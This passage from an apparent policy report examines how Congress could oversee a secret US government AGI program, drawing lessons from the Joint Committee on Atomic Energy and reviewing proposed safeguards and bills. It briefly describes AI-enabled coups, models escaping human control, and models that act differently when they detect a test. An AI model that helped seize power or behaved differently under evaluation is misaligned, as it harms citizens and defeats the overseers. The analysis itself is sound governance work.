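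Davidson and his coauthors describe several ways such officials could escape democratic control. The officials could use AI to target voters with disinformation and win large majorities. They could look for legal loopholes and weaken checks gradually, with an innocent explanation for each step. They could also replace civil servants with loyal AI systems in bodies meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. In one of the report's scenarios, a head of state stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, takes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

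How far officials could outmatch Congress depends on how far Congress's AI lags behind theirs. On METR's tests, the length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, AI that is six months behind the officials' could complete tasks about a third as long, and AI that is 12 months behind could complete tasks about a tenth as long. Those tests mostly involve software, so the gap in persuasion or political strategy could be much smaller.

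The report offers scenarios and does not estimate how many votes superior persuasion would win. Many voters have firm loyalties, and the other side would be campaigning too. Legislatures are more exposed than voters, because a president who wants to protect a program from a ban needs only 34 senators to sustain a veto. A small advantage in persuading or frightening them might be enough. Hacking could also be a serious threat. CIA officers searched the Senate Intelligence Committee's files in 2014 without advanced AI. The committee found out, but it might not detect a search by an agency with much better tools.

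Davidson and his coauthors recommend sharing AI's general abilities in strategy and intellectual work with the public, or at least with auditors, oversight bodies and the legislature. That would narrow the gap between the executive and its overseers, but the executive would decide whether to share a classified system.

### How AI could help the overseers

AI could also make some secret programs easier to investigate. People forget conversations, and Gottlieb could destroy his files. A computer system can automatically record every request and reply, along with who made the request and which version of the model answered. These logs would be the best evidence of deliberate misuse. Davidson and his coauthors recommend reviewing them for patterns, since some misuse is visible only across many sessions.

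Investigators can also rerun an AI system many times in the same situation, which they can't do with a general. In the cyber example, they could change one detail of the foreign probe at a time to see what triggered the attack. They could also check the system's confidence against its record. If it had been 99.7 percent confident in its judgment of each of 2,000 past probes, it should have been wrong about six times. If it had been wrong 60 times, the committee would know that it was overconfident, even if nobody could explain why.

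Testing gives investigators only limited evidence of how an AI system will behave. If a system makes no serious errors in 1,000 independent tests, they can be 95 percent confident that its error rate under those conditions is below about 0.3 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such tests. Even then, real crises may differ from the tests, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

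AI could help legislative staff most with reading. The Senate's investigation of CIA interrogation involved more than six million pages, which would take one person about 80 years to read at 300 pages every working day. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. If a page contains 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $5, a model could read the whole archive once for about $15,000. Staff would still have to check its findings, but they would know which pages to check.

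Each of these benefits depends on access that the executive can refuse.

| Benefit | What overseers need |
|---|---|
| Complete logs | Recording that users cannot switch off, and a copy that the program's managers cannot alter |
| Repeated testing | The exact model, its instructions and tools, realistic data, and testers with clearances |
| Checks for hidden loyalties | The model's inner workings, training data and code, with the history of changes to the code |
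| Help with reading | The documents, and a trusted model on secure computers that the committee controls |

In the interrogation inquiry, the CIA kept control of the files and, according to Senator Feinstein, removed some of them. A model searching the files cannot find documents that have been removed. If the agency also supplied the model, the committee would have to trust that the model would not overlook embarrassing material.

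Deeks suggests that Congress could make AI systems less opaque without inspecting them itself. If committees regularly asked how a system had explained its recommendations, agencies would have a reason to use systems that could explain them. Congress could also stop funding a system until it became accurate enough. But *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), a report on one of Deeks's lectures, notes that members still rely on the executive for information. Members also need staff who can recognize a bad answer.

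Congress has little technical staff of its own. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science and technology. Rozenshtein recommends bringing it back. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has since grown to more than 100 people, but their work ranges from vaccines to spacecraft. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting the GAO's budget almost in half, though the final law kept it level. The GAO has also had trouble getting access to the CIA. One of its senior officials said in 2001 that it had not actively audited the agency since the early 1960s.

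Legislators have started to use AI for ordinary work. In September 2025 the House announced that it would give up to 6,000 staff members access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which it had banned from their computers the year before. Copilot should help with letters and public reports, but using AI to read a secret program's logs would require a separate system on a classified network and staff with the right clearances.

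## Proposed rules for making a secret program answerable

From 1946 to 1977, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a legal right to know what the government was doing with its most secret technology. In a 1961 study, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal called it "probably the most powerful congressional committee in the history of the nation". The committee is the strongest precedent for overseeing a secret AGI program, and several current proposals resemble parts of it, but it also went wrong in a way that a successor could easily repeat.

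### A committee with a right to know

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the bomb program from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The same law created the joint committee, with nine senators and nine representatives. Neither party could hold more than five seats from either chamber. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Pentagon's nuclear work and required every other agency to supply any nuclear information the committee requested.

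Presidents now owe the intelligence committees a duty worded the same way. The atomic committee also had the means to enforce that duty, as the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes. All atomic energy bills had to go through the committee, and no other permanent joint committee in modern times has had the power to write legislation. The atomic committee employed about 20 staff when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks.

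The committee's senators held hearings on nominees to the commission. Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chair in 1953, withheld some information from the committee because he was also President Eisenhower's confidential adviser. He declined a second term in 1958, and the committee approved his successor, John McCone, only after McCone assured members that he shared their view of how to run the commission.

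The committee also insisted on hearing about decisions before they were final. From 1951 the commission had to show the committee any plan to share secret atomic data with another country, then wait 30 days while Congress was in session. Later laws added similar waits for some contracts and some classification decisions. Congress could use the time to block a plan, though the committee usually got its way without a vote. The Supreme Court has since struck down that blocking power, but Congress can still require officials to give notice and wait.

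At least once, the committee made nuclear weapons harder to misuse. In late 1960, several members toured NATO bases in Europe with an expert from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and found American control over the nuclear weapons there alarmingly weak. Their complaints helped persuade President Kennedy to order electronic locks for those weapons in June 1962.

But the committee had no say in whether to use the bomb, because the 1946 act left that to the president. This gap has mattered less than it might have because no president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Officials could use an AGI system every day.

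### From overseer to champion

Green and Rosenthal thought the essence of the committee was its "positive sense of mission". Its members wanted more atomic energy and pushed for the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines and power stations, sometimes against the president's wishes. They also rejected budget limits that ruled out projects they liked. In 1960 one member, Craig Hosmer, complained that nobody was sure which policies the committee should decide and which the commission should.

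These legislators knew about the program and could have stopped parts of it in time, but did not want to. A committee on AGI could develop the same outlook, particularly if the members who volunteered for it were those most eager to beat China.

Exclusive access also kept information from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where they were. He found out only after he joined the joint committee in 1971, and its close relationship with the commission and the Pentagon shocked him. In 1974 he introduced a bill to make the committee report regularly to the Senate. Congress passed a version that covered both chambers and required the reports to be as public as possible. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974) noted that many members felt inadequately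 informed about nuclear matters, although Congress had created the committee 28 years earlier to inform them.

The growth of nuclear power led to the joint committee's downfall. As more power stations opened, people worried about accidents and waste, and critics objected that the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress broke up the commission in 1974, and other committees took over parts of the joint committee's work. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". House Democrats stripped it of its powers in January 1977, and Congress abolished it by law that September. Under the US Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* provisions, the energy secretary and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must now keep the ordinary committees that oversee them "fully and currently informed".

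The committee's critics could see the power stations they complained about, and people who lived near one had a reason to organize. A committee that championed a classified AGI program might never face that kind of opposition.

### Confirmation, allies and a board

Aschenbrenner suggests in Situational Awareness that the Senate confirm the AGI project's key officials, which would revive one of the joint committee's powers. As with McCone, senators could demand promises before an official took over, including a promise to answer their questions. Confirmation would also make misconduct easier to trace, since a named official would be responsible for the program. But senators can use this power only once, before the official has done anything. A president can also delay confirmation by appointing someone temporarily, generally for up to 210 days. If the recent pace on METR's tests continued,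 the length of tasks AI can complete would almost quadruple in that time.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a coalition of democracies would provide "helpful checks and balances". One of his models is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to use atomic weapons against other countries without each other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945, a month before Hiroshima. But the agreement was secret, and when leading members of the joint committee learned of it in 1947, they were outraged that a foreign government had a veto over American weapons. The two governments dropped the veto in January 1948. Needing an ally's consent may restrain a president, but a secret arrangement of this kind does not make the president answerable to voters.

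*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a stronger domestic check, in which Congress would create a board of civilian technical experts with the legal power to stop the project from going ahead. At four points, the project's staff would have to convince a supermajority of the board that a model was safe: before training it, after the main stage of training, before using it inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems or data. Board members would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors.

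Such a board could stop the program, and it would have to decide before the most dangerous steps. But it would judge only technical safety, such as whether a model might escape human control, so it could approve a perfectly obedient model that the president planned to use against political opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to keep the board out of decisions about how to use AI strategically, partly so that it does not become too powerful itself, and leaves the wider risk of concentrated power outside the proposal's scope.

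A president might also try to control the board by replacing its members. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the closest existing body is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five commissioners make binding rules for reactors. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause.

### Sign-offs, reports and refusals

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) draw on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists to propose rules modeled on the chain of command for nuclear weapons. They want several people to approve major decisions independently, and they consider using codes or keys to authenticate instructions to the most dangerous models. If a model became persuasive enough, nobody on the project would be allowed to use it alone. Researchers would have a duty to report problems and would talk directly to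 overseers, so managers could not filter the information. This would help expose misconduct, at least inside the government. They do not specify how many people must approve a decision or which decisions count as major.

Nuclear rules also do little to restrain the president. Two officers must act together to launch a missile, but the president can give the order alone. Since 2016 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey have repeatedly introduced bills to require a declaration of war before a nuclear first strike, and none has passed. An AGI project with the same chain of command would be much better protected against misuse by a rogue officer than by the president.

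Harris and Harris's funding plan would weaken Congress further. They recommend money that does not expire, so that budget disputes cannot freeze the project, and they acknowledge that Congress would give up some power by granting it. The project would no longer depend on an annual funding vote, which is Congress's easiest chance to stop a program.

Deeks suggests a framework law for high-risk national security AI, modeled on the law for covert action. The president would presumably have to approve such uses in writing, which would make it hard to blame a subordinate or contractor later. If the law applied to any sufficiently powerful system, regardless of its use, it could also cover uses against Americans and stop agencies from labeling a program differently to get weaker reporting rules. But unless Congress wrote stricter terms than the covert action law has, it would be entitled only to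 notice, which a president could delay or limit to the Gang of Eight.

If Congress cannot agree on a framework law, Deeks wants it at least to require regular reports on national security AI. She also proposes a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with a permanent staff, to serve as an in-house think tank. This committee would help legislators with the double black box, but it would not make them more willing to challenge a program, just as plenty of expertise did not make the atomic committee more willing.

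In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules meant to make lawful conduct depend less on the people in charge. They recommend building AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, banning the use of government AI for partisan purposes, and sharing access to AI's abilities more widely. To divide authority, the military would buy its AI from several suppliers, and no single person could direct enough military AI to seize power. These rules could help even when the executive is willing to break the law, because the AI systems needed to carry out an illegal order would be built to refuse it.

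The system would still need someone's interpretation of the law. In February 2025 Trump signed an order that made his legal opinions and the attorney general's binding on executive branch employees. An AI system that followed the same rule would not refuse anything the president had declared lawful. Outside auditors could check for such a rule, but only if the executive gave them access.

| Proposal | What it mainly improves | When it acts |
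|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | Tracing conduct to a named official | Before use, but only once |
| Board with binding votes | Power to stop the program in time | Before training and internal use |
| Several sign-offs and a duty to report | Power to stop a decision; discovery inside the program | Sign-offs before use, most reports after |
| Framework law | Discovery by Congress; tracing conduct to the president | Presidential approval before use, some reports after |
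| Joint committee on AI | Discovery and understanding | Mostly after, unless officials must give notice and wait |
| Systems that refuse illegal orders | Obedience to the law | At the moment of use |
| Shared access to AI | Overseers' ability to investigate | Before and after |
| Divided authority | Power to refuse | Before use |

None of these rules gives legislators a reason to want to restrain the program. Regular public reports, like those Symington secured in 1974, might help by involving legislators who had not chosen to work on the subject.

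### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had in early December 2026 to regulate frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. If the regulator shared its findings, Congress would learn more about what AI can do. But the regulator would be part of the executive, so it would be a poor source of information about the executive's own secret uses of AI.

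Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but a model supplied only to an intelligence agency might never count as released. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might notice that a large share of a company's computing was going to an unnamed customer, but they would report to the same government that was running the secret program. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

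In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Monitors could fill part of the gap if they had security clearances and a legal duty to report government misuse to both parties in Congress. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. These auditors would help Congress only if they could see classified work and report on it.

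Any bill that has not become law by January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends, will have to start again. Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law on the last day of this Congress, they would not start until July 2028, four months before the presidential election.

### When the president's party controls Congress

If the president's party controlled both chambers, its senators could confirm the project's leaders, and its members would run a joint committee on AI. Guaranteed seats would let the minority party see the program's secrets. But on a committee like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the minority's eight members out of 18 could not issue a subpoena on their own.

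A board that had to approve each step would do better, because the program could not proceed without its approval. Hastings-Woodhouse also considers the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a model. It has up to five members, no more than three from one party. If a supermajority meant four votes out of five, at least one would have to come from outside the president's party. But the president would nominate the members and could look for people who opposed the president's party in name only, and the Senate majority would have little reason to object.

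A friendly Congress could also repeal the rules, though this would usually take 60 votes in the Senate. Rules passed under divided government could therefore remain after one party took control, but passing them would require the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Legislators would have the most leverage if the president needed money for a national project. Harris and Harris expect that any major government funding would need Congress's support, but a president who used a company's existing model might not have to ask Congress for much money.

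### When the decisive use takes three weeks

Suppose officials use a secret system for three weeks to hack and discredit the opposition's leaders just before an election. A quarterly review, an inspector general's audit or a report due 48 hours after the operation would come too late to stop it. Requiring them could still deter officials who feared exposure. But a successful operation might help keep in power the people who could bury the findings.

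Rules that require approval before use could stop the operation. A 30-day wait like the atomic committee's would be longer than the whole campaign. But the military could not wait 30 days to answer a cyberattack. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 offers a compromise. The government normally needs a secret court's approval to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize the wiretap immediately but must apply to the court within seven days.

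Congress could write similar rules for AGI, approving defined defensive uses in advance and requiring a judge's approval for uses aimed at Americans. Federal judges serve for life, so this check would not depend on which party controlled Congress. The emergency exception would need tight limits, because officials could complete a third of a three-week operation in seven days.

Officials can ignore an approval rule, as the Bush administration did with its warrantless wiretapping. A technical lock would be harder to bypass. It could prevent the system from performing certain tasks without a digital key held outside the program, much as American nuclear weapons in Europe came to need a code.

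Choosing who holds the key would be difficult. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not give the job of carrying out the law to an official it can remove. A key holder who answered to Congress would therefore probably be unconstitutional, while one in the executive branch might be easy for the president to replace. A judge could hold the key for uses against Americans, but courts would be reluctant to approve military operations.

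### Speed and security

Aschenbrenner expects the critical year of AI development to be "more like fighting a war" than like years of careful evaluations. Leaders might have to decide whether to delay a training run for three months and let China pull ahead. Harris and Harris also say that checks and balances slow progress.

At METR's latest growth rate for task length, a week's pause would leave the project about 4 percent behind where it would otherwise have been, and a 30-day pause would leave it about 17 percent behind. If each of the board's four votes on a model stopped work for a week, the total delay would be about a month. A project with a lead of several months could accept that delay, but a project level with its rival might not want to.

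Requiring approval for particular uses would slow the program less, because development could continue while officials waited for approval. Harris and Harris suggest letting a few people make narrowly defined urgent decisions and sending other decisions to officials with more democratic accountability. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single national project would not have to weaken its safety limits to keep up with a less careful American company.

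Oversight carries a security risk, because every additional person who knows a secret is another target for spies. Harris and Harris want the project to hold information about major decisions closely, and they warn that even freedom-of-information requests could reveal sensitive details about its data centers. But a committee mainly needs to know who is using the system, against whom and for what purpose, while China would gain most from the model itself and the methods used to train it. Harris and Harris also argue that credible democratic oversight would help the United States win support from other countries in a race with China.

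The atomic committee's own security record was mixed. In November 1949 one of its members, Senator Edwin Johnson, mentioned on television that American scientists were trying to build a much more powerful bomb. President Truman was furious, but the remark also gave the public an early hint of the hydrogen bomb while he was still deciding whether to go ahead with it. In January 1953, on a train, the physicist John Wheeler lost several pages about the hydrogen bomb from a secret history that the committee's staff had compiled. Far more damaging leaks came from scientists inside the program, such as Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union.
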